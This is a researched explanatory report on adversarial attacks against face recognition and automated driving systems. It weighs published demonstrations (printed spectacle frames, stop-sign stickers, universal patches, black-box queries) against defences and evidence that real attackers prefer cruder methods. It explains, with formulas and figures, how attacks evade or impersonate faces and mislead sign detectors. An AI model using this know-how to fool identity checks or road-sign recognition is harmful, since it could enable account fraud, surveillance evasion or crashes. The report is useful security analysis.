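# Adversarial attacks on deployed face recognition and driving systems: misuse risk and practical reach

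## How these vision systems work and what an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to what a camera records, or to the image file the system receives, that makes the recognition software make an error the attacker wants. Face recognition products and automated driving systems are possible targets because they rely on neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that developers tune on example images, with no written rule for what makes a face or a stop sign. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the modern method to 2013, when two research groups independently worked out how to compute the necessary changes instead of guessing at them.

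Researchers later extended these attacks from image files to physical objects. In early demonstrations, printed spectacle frames made a face recognition model mistake the wearer for somebody else, and black and white stickers made a classifier misread road signs. People who accept all of these results still disagree about how much danger they imply for a bank's login page or a car on a public road. Much of the disagreement is over how a product's other components affect what it does when one model makes an error.

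### From a camera to a face match

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, which the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in the camera image, and software then aligns it. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), the software usually estimates the position of five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks line up with a standard template, and crops away everything around the face. The network's input is often only 112 pixels square, too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs, even when the original picture was thousands of pixels wide.

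The feature extractor is a neural network that turns this crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates for the face. Developers train it on many photographs of many people until embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart, whatever the light or pose. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a camera surveillance system, stores 512 numbers per enrolled face, about two kilobytes.

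The comparator is usually a few lines of code. A common choice is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so only direction affects the score. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

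No two photographs of a face are identical, so the software applies a match threshold, the score above which it treats two faces as the same person. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35. Whoever deploys the system chooses the threshold based on how often it may accept a stranger (the false match rate), and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plotted this rate against the threshold to inform that choice. A higher threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more legitimate users.

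Each developer uses its own scale for the scores, which are not percentages even though they often look like them. The National Academies list some scales that run from 0 to 1, one from 0 to 19,000 and one from 2 to 3. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) gives a default threshold of 0.8 for Amazon's commercial face comparison service and a cosine threshold of about 0.34 for many research models. Comparing those two numbers doesn't show which system is stricter.

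A comparator also cannot tell a face from a good photograph of that face. Products that unlock phones or open bank accounts therefore tend to add a liveness check, which uses software, and sometimes extra hardware, to gather additional signals and test whether a live person is in front of the camera. This is a separate component with its own errors, and an attacker who beats the comparator may still fail the liveness check.

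### Matching one face or searching millions

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes verification from identification. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a face against a single claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database for anyone who resembles the face. According to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), a search has two settings: how many candidates to return, and how similar a candidate must be to be included.

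In either use, an attacker may be attempting impersonation, which means being recognised as a specific other person, or dodging, which means not being recognised as oneself. Suppose Alice and Bob are both enrolled in a system with a threshold of 0.35, and Alice alters a photograph of herself in two ways. The scores below are invented.

| Photograph of Alice | Score against Alice | Score against Bob | Outcome at a threshold of 0.35 |
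|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.80 | 0.10 | Matches Alice |
| Alteration A | 0.30 | 0.20 | Matches nobody: dodging succeeds |
| Alteration B | 0.40 | 0.45 | Matches Bob and Alice: impersonation succeeds, dodging fails |

If Alice claims to be Bob at a one-to-one check, alteration B gets her through. In a one-to-many search, the same picture puts Bob first on the list and Alice second, so it does little to hide her. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which successful impersonation also did not guarantee a successful dodge. If the threshold is raised to 0.50, the same picture no longer impersonates anyone but becomes a successful dodge.

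An attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the intended error, means little unless the threshold is known. Parlayıcı and colleagues set theirs so that a model wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of strangers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) allows 5%, which implies a lower threshold on the same model and makes dodging harder. Cropping also changes the threshold. For MobileFace, a widely used small model, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the 1% threshold was 0.288 on aligned crops and 0.402 on whole photographs, so a score of 0.35 would count as a match on aligned crops but not on whole photographs.

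Criminal investigators commonly search without a similarity threshold. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, whether or not the person is in the database, and an officer compares the pictures. To evade such a search, a person has to make their own entry rank so low that the officer never reaches it, or look unconvincing if the officer does.

### From sensors to the brakes

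A driving system starts from a stream of images, and often from lidar as well, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance and shape of what lies around the car. In the conventional design an object detector takes each camera frame and outputs boxes with labels such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. It typically uses a Kalman filter, a method that predicts where each object should appear next and corrects the prediction when the next frame arrives, so that one missed detection does not erase an object. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. (Some newer systems train a single network to go from sensor data to driving commands, and the separate stages partly disappear.)

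If a car has both cameras and lidar, its software can combine their data. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera network leaves the pedestrian's shape in the lidar data. Lidar helps less with a defaced sign, because shape and distance reveal little about what the sign means.

Driving systems also differ in who must watch the road. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) summarises the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise throughout and take over when something goes wrong. Most systems on sale to private buyers are driver assistance of this sort. In a driverless car, nobody on board has to supervise. If the software misses a stop sign, an attentive Level 2 driver can still brake,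 whereas a driverless car has only its other sensors, map and fallback routines. The result of an attack demonstration on one kind of car therefore does not carry over to the other.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model makes an error it would not make on the unaltered input. For a model f that sorts images into classes, the attacker starts from an image x, treats it as a long list of pixel values, and looks for a small change d such that

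f(x + d) = t, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here t is the output the attacker has chosen and ε is the maximum size of the change. Yan and Yin call this a targeted attack. An untargeted attack only requires that the output be wrong. In face recognition, impersonation requires the embedding of x + d to have a similarity score above the threshold against the target person, while dodging requires a score below the threshold against the attacker's own enrolled face.

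Trying changes at random would take far too long. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which states for every pixel value how much the score would rise if that value went up slightly. Developers already compute gradients to train a network, where they ask how each internal parameter affects the error. The attacker holds the parameters still and asks the same question about the pixels. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction helps:

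x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

This works even when each change is tiny because the effects add up. A colour image 112 pixels square contains 37,632 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level, out of 255, shifts the score by one millionth. If the attacker changes every value by 16 levels, the cap that Parlayıcı and colleagues use for their standard attack, and always in the direction that raises the score, the total shift is about 0.60. That would lift Alice's score against Bob from 0.10 to 0.70. Random noise of the same strength would push about as many values the wrong way as the right way, so its typical net effect would be near 0.003.

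The sum is a good estimate only for small changes to the image, because the gradient changes as the image does. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and bring the image back within the cap whenever the total change exceeds it. Researchers call this projected gradient descent.

An attacker who works with physical objects cannot adjust every pixel in the frame. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the physical version as

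x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where p is a pattern and M is a mask, equal to 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The limit now falls on area and shape. Inside a sticker or a spectacle frame the change can be as strong as the printer allows, and a bystander will usually see it, though perhaps without guessing its purpose. The pattern also has to keep working as the camera's distance, angle and lighting vary. Attackers deal with this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation.

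An attacker targeting a driving system usually wants it either to miss a real object (a hiding attack) or to detect one that is not there (an appearing attack).

### What the attacker can see

Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's internal parameters, which outsiders seldom have, so researchers classify attacks by the attacker's level of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. NIST treats this more as a worst-case test of a system than as a description of a typical attacker. Black-box access ranges from seeing the model's outputs to seeing nothing.

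An attacker's options against a black-box system depend heavily on what the system returns. Some commercial face comparison services return a similarity or confidence score with each answer. This allows a score-based attack, in which the attacker tries small changes and keeps those that move the score in the right direction. A locked phone only unlocks or stays locked, so the attacker is left with a decision-based attack and gets much less information from each attempt.

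An attacker who cannot query the target, or does not want to risk it, can use a transfer attack. They compute an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model of their own to which they have full white-box access, and hope that the target makes the same mistake. It often does, which NIST attributes to separately trained models learning overlapping boundaries between classes. Researchers commonly test for this by building the attack on three face models and scoring it on a fourth. Kim and colleagues note that transfer attacks tend to succeed less often than methods that adapt each query to the last answer, but that those methods need so many queries that an operator can look for the pattern.

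Real systems do not always fit neatly into these categories. *City Sentinel* takes its face detector and embedding network from InsightFace, a public software project. An outsider who learned the same about an installed system could download the same family of components and build a surrogate very close to the target without seeing the product's code. NIST calls this middle ground gray-box. Using public components may therefore leave a vendor's model less secret than the vendor thinks.

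### Getting the image in

An attacker also needs a way to put the altered image in front of the model. In a presentation attack, they show the camera something false, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a pair of patterned glasses. They can also use light. The survey of physical attacks by Wang, Zhou and colleagues covers visible light projected onto the face and infrared sources, alongside stickers and accessories. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera. NIST's definition of *injection attack* covers any case in which an attacker supplies untrusted biometric information or media to a program, such as a forged video of a user. Biometric Update's *Injection Attack Detection Market Report and Buyers Guide* (2026) lists among the usual tools virtual cameras and emulators, which are software that imitates a real camera or phone.

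How subtle an alteration can be depends on how it reaches the system. Faint pixel changes rarely survive a printer, a lens and a change of angle. An injected file can keep every value the attacker computed, at least until the product's software compresses or resizes it. The two routes also require different defences, since a liveness check that looks for the edge of a mask may miss a clean injected video. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the latest revision of NIST's digital identity guidelines added requirements for detecting injection.

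An attack by either route need not involve an adversarial example. Holding a photograph of Bob up to a camera is a presentation attack, but the face model correctly recognizes Bob, and any failure is in the liveness check. An injection attack that feeds in a face-swapped video through a virtual camera is similar. Statistics on presentation and injection attacks therefore mostly count attacks other than those studied in adversarial research.

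Altered images can also get into a recognition system without a break-in, when people post altered photographs of themselves and whoever collects the pictures feeds them into the system. *AuraMask* (2026), a tool for making photo filters against face recognition, assumes that somebody photographs a stranger in the street and tries to match the picture to altered photos on a social media profile.

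### Fooling a model and fooling a product

An attack succeeds at the model level if it causes an error in one model's output, and at the system level if it makes the whole product do the wrong thing, such as opening an account to the wrong person or running a stop line. Most published success rates are model-level, and system-level rates can be very different.

In face recognition, some of that distance comes from routine steps such as cropping and resizing. Parlayıcı and colleagues read the released code of published methods for protecting photographs and found that nearly all of them tested the face model on a whole photograph or a rough box around the head. Deployed systems, as far as the researchers know, align the face first. When they ran the same altered photographs through both kinds of preparation, the success rate of a standard dodging attack fell from 54.8% to 24.4% with alignment.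 The aligned crop samples the face at a different scale and on a different grid of points, so a fine pattern that fits one grid is partly lost on another. In a separate test, moving the sampling points by half an output pixel lowered the same attack's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points.

However, including the alignment step in the attack's own gradient calculation brought success on aligned faces back up to 74.6%. The original attack failed because it lacked information about the pipeline, and that information is fairly standard across the industry. The test also didn't cover a complete product, which may add a liveness check, a limit on attempts or a human reviewer.

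In driving, the outcome depends more on the later stages. *AD$^2$* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which run the software over recorded drives, from closed-loop tests, in which each decision changes what the car meets next. Only a closed-loop test can show whether a missed detection leads to a missed stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran a closed-loop test of published attacks on stop signs. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them at the roadside as a driver would see them, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then fed those miss rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The best attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time overall, but the car never ran the stop line in simulation, at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

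The reason is the distance at which the misses happened. Detectors often miss distant signs, altered or not, and much of the attacks' effect was at long range, but the car only needs to detect the sign by the time it has to brake. At 30 miles an hour, it had to brake about 15 metres from the sign, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. A car at that speed crosses those five metres in a little over a third of a second, or about seven frames at 20 frames a second. Even if an attack had a 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the others, it would hide the sign in all seven less than 3% of the time.

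The simulation dropped detections at random in each frame, at the measured rate. This assumes that misses are independent, which is likely to make the car look safer than it is. On a real approach, neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so a pattern that works in one is more likely to work in the next, and long unbroken runs of misses should be more common than in the simulation. The zero result also comes from attacks designed with only the detector in mind. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car must react, the violation rate in simulation rose by around 70%.

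## The case that deployed vision systems are dangerously exposed

Many researchers who study these attacks think the danger is already here. Wang and colleagues write that physical attacks can compromise a wide range of security applications now in use, and Yan and Yin call adversarial examples a huge risk to automated driving. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has six premises:

1. An attacker can compute an error on demand, without waiting for the model to make one.
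2. The error survives printing and changes of distance, angle and light.
3. The attacker does not need the model's internal parameters.
4. Vendors build many products on the same few models, so one successful attack works in many places.
5. A victim cannot replace a face as they would replace a password.
6. The available defences are incomplete.

People who think deployed vision systems are dangerously exposed can accept the zero result in the simulated stop-sign test by Wang, Luo and colleagues. Earlier attacks were designed without considering braking distance, so their failure does not show that the car is safe.

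### Paper frames that changed a face's identity

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula et al., 2016) showed that an attacker who controls only their own appearance could fool a face recognition model by wearing printed spectacle frames.

The researchers attacked three neural networks to which they had white-box access. The largest, which another group had trained, recognised 2,622 celebrities. The researchers reused 37 of its 39 layers to train two smaller networks to recognise celebrities and some of the researchers themselves, one covering ten people and the other 143. Each network gave a probability for every person on its list and chose the most probable, rather than comparing embeddings.

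On image files, the attack succeeded every time when it could change any pixel of the face, and the average change was only 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning a pattern, however, introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would have drowned so faint a signal. The team therefore confined the change to the spectacle frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there vary freely. To choose the colours, they minimised

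Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where r is the pattern on the frames and t is the person to impersonate. The loss is small when the network f gives t a high probability. The sum runs over many photographs x of the attacker, so that the pattern does not depend on one pose or expression. TV, or total variation, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. A low value means smooth areas of colour, which cameras capture better and which look more natural. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

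The non-printability score (NPS) keeps the colours within the printer's range. The team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. A pixel's score is the product of its distances to all 30, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. For dodging, the attacker reverses the first term to minimise the probability assigned to their own name.

Three of the researchers then wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print. The computation took up to four and a half hours on a laptop. They photographed themselves at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, keeping their expressions neutral and varying their pose slightly. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of the images. Impersonation succeeded less consistently, especially once the team required the winning probability to exceed a threshold (0.85 for the small network, 0.90 for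 the larger one).

| People the network knew | Impersonation | Target was the most probable name | Target also exceeded the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Author A as Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Author B as author C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Author C as Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Author A as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Author B as Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
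| 143 | Author C as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Success depended heavily on the pair of attacker and target. This may reassure a particular target, but it should reassure the system's operator less, because an attacker who only wants to get in can choose the enrolled person who is easiest to imitate. What the network had learned about glasses could also interfere with the pattern. Author C never fooled the ten-person network with ordinary-sized frames, probably because he was the only person who wore glasses in its training photographs. He needed frames that covered 10% of the image.

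Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) later improved the glasses in *Adversarial Generative Nets* and concluded that such attacks were more dangerous than earlier work had shown.

### Averaging over many views

A few dozen photographs from one room cover a narrow range of conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a more general method, expectation over transformation. They searched for an altered input x′ that maximises

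E[ log P(t | g(x′)) − λ · d(g(x′), g(x)) ]

Here g is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or camera noise, and E is the average over all of them. P(t | g(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the target class t after the transformation. The function d measures how visible the attacker's change is, and λ sets how much visibility counts. Each step of the search uses a fresh batch of simulated views.

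The logarithm heavily penalizes failure from any one angle. Suppose pattern A gives the target a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.05 from the side, while pattern B gives it 0.70 from both. The average logarithm is −1.50 for A and −0.36 for B, so B scores much higher in the search because it works moderately well from both angles.

The team used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle and took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 photographs. Fooling a classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a stronger and more visible change to the object. Still, *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls the method the standard pipeline for physical attacks.

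### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took the approach outdoors. Their method, RP2 (short for Robust Physical Perturbations), minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + g(M · δ)), t) ]

The pattern is δ, and J is the loss for the target class t. The mask M again confines the pattern to chosen areas, here on the sign. The team shaped the mask to look like ordinary graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore. The average covers both simulated changes and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. The function g turns or shrinks the pattern to match the sign in each picture. The NPS term comes from the spectacle-frame experiment.

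The team trained two sign classifiers of its own. One covered 17 common American signs and was right on 91% of test images. The other was trained on a German dataset, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was right on 95.7%. In stationary tests at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, black and white stickers made the first classifier read a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every position. Stickers that imitated written graffiti caused the same error in 66.67% of positions. Black and white stickers made the second classifier read the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80", the intended error, in 80% of positions.

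For the road test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles an hour. They classified every tenth frame. The stickers caused the intended error in 84.8% of those frames for the first classifier and 87.5% for the second. A car will probably combine several frames before it acts, but an error that occurs in more than four frames in five would usually still be the majority result.

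But the phone did not drive the car, and the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classification. With partly random crops, the rate of the intended error fell to an average of 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although the classifiers still misread the sign in some way 90% and 100% of the time. A working car also has to find the sign. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group showed that these signs did not fool the best object detectors of the day. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of RP2 did fool a detector. Other researchers have since tried altered signs on production cars.

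### A pattern for other people to print

The spectacle frames worked for one wearer, and the stickers for one kind of sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues removed this restriction in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They optimised a round sticker over many unrelated photographs, at random positions, sizes and rotations, until it pushed a classifier towards one chosen answer in almost any scene. A classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but when the sticker was placed beside the banana, the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence.

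The researchers explain that such a classifier must give a single label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most salient one, and the sticker is more salient to the network than any real object. By the same reasoning, they expected an object detector to report an extra toaster and still find the banana. That would limit such a sticker to making false objects appear, and an attacker who wants to hide something would need a different objective.

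An attacker can also use a sticker that someone else designed. Brown and colleagues point out that someone could make a patch offline and share it on the internet for others to print. Its users would need no mathematics and no knowledge of the scene. Face attacks are harder to share this way because a pattern optimised for one wearer may fail on another. Wang and colleagues report that universal patterns, which are meant to work across many inputs, are hard to optimise and succeed less often.

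### Without the parameters, and across products

The argument is weakest for attackers without inside access. RP2 needed the classifier's parameters. Eykholt and colleagues justified this partly by saying that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model, but they left black-box attacks an open question.

Sharif and colleagues did try a commercial service, Face++, which at the time let customers upload labelled photographs and trained a recogniser on them. It returned the three most probable names with confidence scores. The team trained it on the same ten people and used the scores to guide a search for frame colours. All four attempted impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, when the free allowance was 50,000 a month. However, the researchers altered only image files and did not print these frames. A ten-person recogniser is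 also an easier target than a database of millions, because if a pattern makes the attacker unrecognisable, there are only nine other names the recogniser can return.

More recent work has combined limited access with a physical test. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a face patch that starts blank and gains one soft blob at a time, guided only by a model's output scores. The printed patch hid its wearers from ArcFace, the model that had supplied those scores. ArcFace is a research model, not a complete product.

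Transfer attacks would remove the need for scores. Brown and colleagues trained one patch on four classifiers and found that it also worked on a fifth. A printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only if it filled a large part of the picture. This may be partly because they had not optimised the colours for printing. Wang and colleagues still list reliable transfer to commercial and confidential systems among the field's unsolved problems.

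If attacks do transfer between models, shared components multiply the effect. Some developers use public components, as *City Sentinel* does. Developers also commonly save time by adding new layers to a network that somebody else has trained, as the spectacle-frame team did, so two products from different companies may share most of their layers. An attack developed once could then work on every product built on those layers, and each product would need a patch. How often one attack works on several products has to be measured, because vendors also retrain models, add other sensors and choose their own thresholds.

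### A face cannot be reissued

Unlike a leaked password, a face can't be replaced, and most people show theirs to every camera they pass. An attacker can often find online the photographs needed to impersonate someone. Sharif and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures downloaded from social networks were enough on their own to fool face recognition, though liveness checks can largely stop that simpler attack.

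This premise is true, but it proves less than it first appears to. A patterned eyeglass frame that lets an attacker pass for Bob exploits the model as well as Bob's face, so the operator can replace the model and recompute everyone's embeddings. This stops the attack only if the new model makes different enough mistakes that the pattern doesn't transfer to it. Bob can't change anything himself, so he depends on the operator to act.

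### How far defences have come

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Developers attack their own model while they train it, and tune the parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner step of adversarial training finds the altered image x′, within a fixed limit on the size of the change, that most increases the network's error. The outer step adjusts the network to give that image its correct label y. This training protects the network only partly, and it makes the network less accurate on unaltered images.

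In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured both effects for 186 publicly listed robust models. The best one on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, labelled 78.80% of unaltered images correctly and 62.12% under a strong automated attack. An attacker could therefore break about one in five of the model's correct answers. The best undefended model scored 91.00% on unaltered images, 12.2 percentage points higher than the best robust model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust model scored 8.5 points lower on average.

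The newest model on that list dates from 2024, but newer tests of other public models show no better results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested one model, which scored 79.1% on unaltered images and 53.1% under the same kind of attack. In both cases the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, a quarter of what Parlayıcı and colleagues allowed against face models, while an attacker using a sticker isn't bound by that limit.

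Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the distance within which no alteration can change that answer:

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the winning class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, p_A at 0.9 and p_B at 0.1, R is about 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a face crop 112 pixels square, alters each value by less than one brightness level. Turning a single pixel from black to white already exceeds R. The guarantee holds for changes smaller than R, but it offers no protection against patterned glasses, which change the image by much more than that.

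PatchCleanser, a certified defence against patches such as stickers, covers parts of the picture with masks, arranged so that at least one mask completely covers any patch up to a given size. Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. When a mask covers the sticker, the classifier outputs "stop", and it should still do so when the software adds a second mask anywhere else. When the first mask misses the sticker, the classifier may output "speed limit", but that label changes once a second mask covers the sticker. The software chooses the label that stays the same under every second mask. If the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch up to that size can change the final output, whatever its pattern.

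Certified defences against adversarial patches now work fairly well on ImageNet. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) certified 75.5% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.5%, close to the undefended model's 84.8%.

Traffic signs are harder to defend by masking, because a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign once a mask covers the digits. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified just 4.8% of sign images with a normally trained network. Training the network on masked signs raised the figure to 60.0%, but accuracy on clean signs fell from 99.2% without any defence to 93.7% with it. The defence can also take up to 666 passes through the network for one image, or 13,320 passes a second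 for a single sign filmed at 20 frames a second.

The 2% and 2.4% guarantees assume one small square patch, so they would not have covered either of the original attacks. RP2 used several separate stickers, and the spectacle frames stretched across the face, so a mask big enough to hide the frames would also hide the eyes.

A less demanding defence checks the input and raises a warning without trying to recover the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes one such method, which achieved certified accuracy within 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points of clean accuracy on three datasets, including one of traffic signs. A phone can respond to a warning by asking for a passcode, but a driverless car has no equally easy fallback, and an attacker who can trigger warnings at will can still disrupt it. Checks without a guarantee need less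 computation, but Lyu and colleagues note that they often fail once an attacker designs the pattern with the check in mind. Online services can also watch for suspicious sequences of queries, but this doesn't catch a pattern computed elsewhere.

### Which premises need evidence from products

Experiments on research models are enough to show that an attacker who has a model's parameters can compute inputs that cause errors at will, that printed patterns can keep working from many views, and that published defences leave gaps. We already know without experiments that faces are permanent.

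The claims about attacks without inside access and about shared models concern how a commercial face service or a carmaker's software responds to a pattern made by an outsider. The founding experiments provide little evidence on this beyond four digital impersonations on Face++ and a phone app that reacted only to an oversized sticker. Product tests are also relevant to the claims about physical survival and defences, because other parts of a product may stop a pattern that fools its model, and vendors may use unpublished defences.

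## The case that real attackers use simpler methods

Sceptics mostly accept the experiments with glasses, stickers and patches, but they doubt that criminals have much use for these techniques. Someone who wants to get into a bank account or past a camera will choose the easiest method that works, which is seldom to compute an adversarial example. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that it is unclear how the usual research assumptions apply to deployed vision models, and that attackers have other methods. If the sceptics are right, recorded attacks on face recognition and driving systems should mostly involve masks, swapped faces and physical obstruction, and very few should use gradient-based methods.

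### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. In well over fifty papers they found the same hypothetical attacker, who is given a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small limit, like the ε defined earlier. Co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped introduce that limit to create a toy problem that was easy to score. He hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but the best ones do not seem to.

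To describe more realistic opponents, the team asked whether the attacker needs one particular error or any error, how much they know about the model, and whether the defender can adapt after seeing an attack. They also asked what the attacker is free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes no human could detect | None found |
| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
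| Anything that looks unsuspicious to a human | Walking past guards and cameras in disguise when banned from a building |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing case of a real product in which an attacker would need undetectable changes, although nearly every defence paper assumed something closest to that situation. Some attackers already make visible changes. People who pirate boxing matches, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

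Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether a motivated attacker would prefer a computed pattern to a method without machine learning. To make a car miss a stop sign, an attacker can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no expertise and works in any light and on any detector. At a checkpoint with a guard, patterned glasses fool only the camera, so an impostor would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools both. If a traffic camera's software misreads a number plate, a human may check the photograph, so a driver would do better with a retractable cover or fake mud.

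The stop sign comparison is less decisive than it looks. A fallen sign endangers human drivers too, so somebody is likely to report it. Stickers that pass for graffiti affect only automated cars and may stay up longer because people can still read the sign. They can also cause those cars to misclassify the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtler attack can give the attacker deniability and time. Knocking the sign over is still easier for someone who only wants to cause a crash, but stickers might suit someone who wants to discredit one company's cars.

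The paper also shows that a defence against slight changes may do little against crude ones. The researchers tested the best defended model for handwritten digits by drawing a line across the image at a random angle. Without knowing anything about the model's parameters, they needed a median of only six queries to find an error.

Goodfellow's co-authors treated a model's ordinary error rate as a guide to its security, because an attacker can keep submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. By that standard, an error found by computation can be much more useful to an attacker than one found by chance.

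### What security teams find

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares research on adversarial attacks with what security companies see. Its authors include staff of Meta, the antivirus maker Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" describes Facebook's spam defence as four layers. The first three look for automated behaviour, fake or hijacked accounts, and unusual activity such as acting too fast. Deep learning models then examine the content of a picture in the fourth. A spammer whose post disappears usually doesn't learn which layer caught it, and the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need tend to trigger the first layer. A bank's app can add similar checks on the phone and account to a face match. A car's camera has no such protection, because an attacker can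 put up a sign without using an account.

The team looked for real-world adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login pages that imitate a known company. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two team members reviewed about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, then worked out what had confused the detector in each.

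They found blurred logos on 23 pages, cropping on 20 and no company name on 16. On 25 pages, the attackers had altered the style of the company's name. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires computing gradients. They caution that they cannot be certain how any given page was made without asking the attackers.

This sample would also miss strong adversarial examples, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A strong adversarial example makes a model confidently wrong, so the detector would have passed such a page as harmless and no analyst would have seen it. The finding is good evidence that crude tricks are common and partly successful, but it does little to show that nobody uses anything better.

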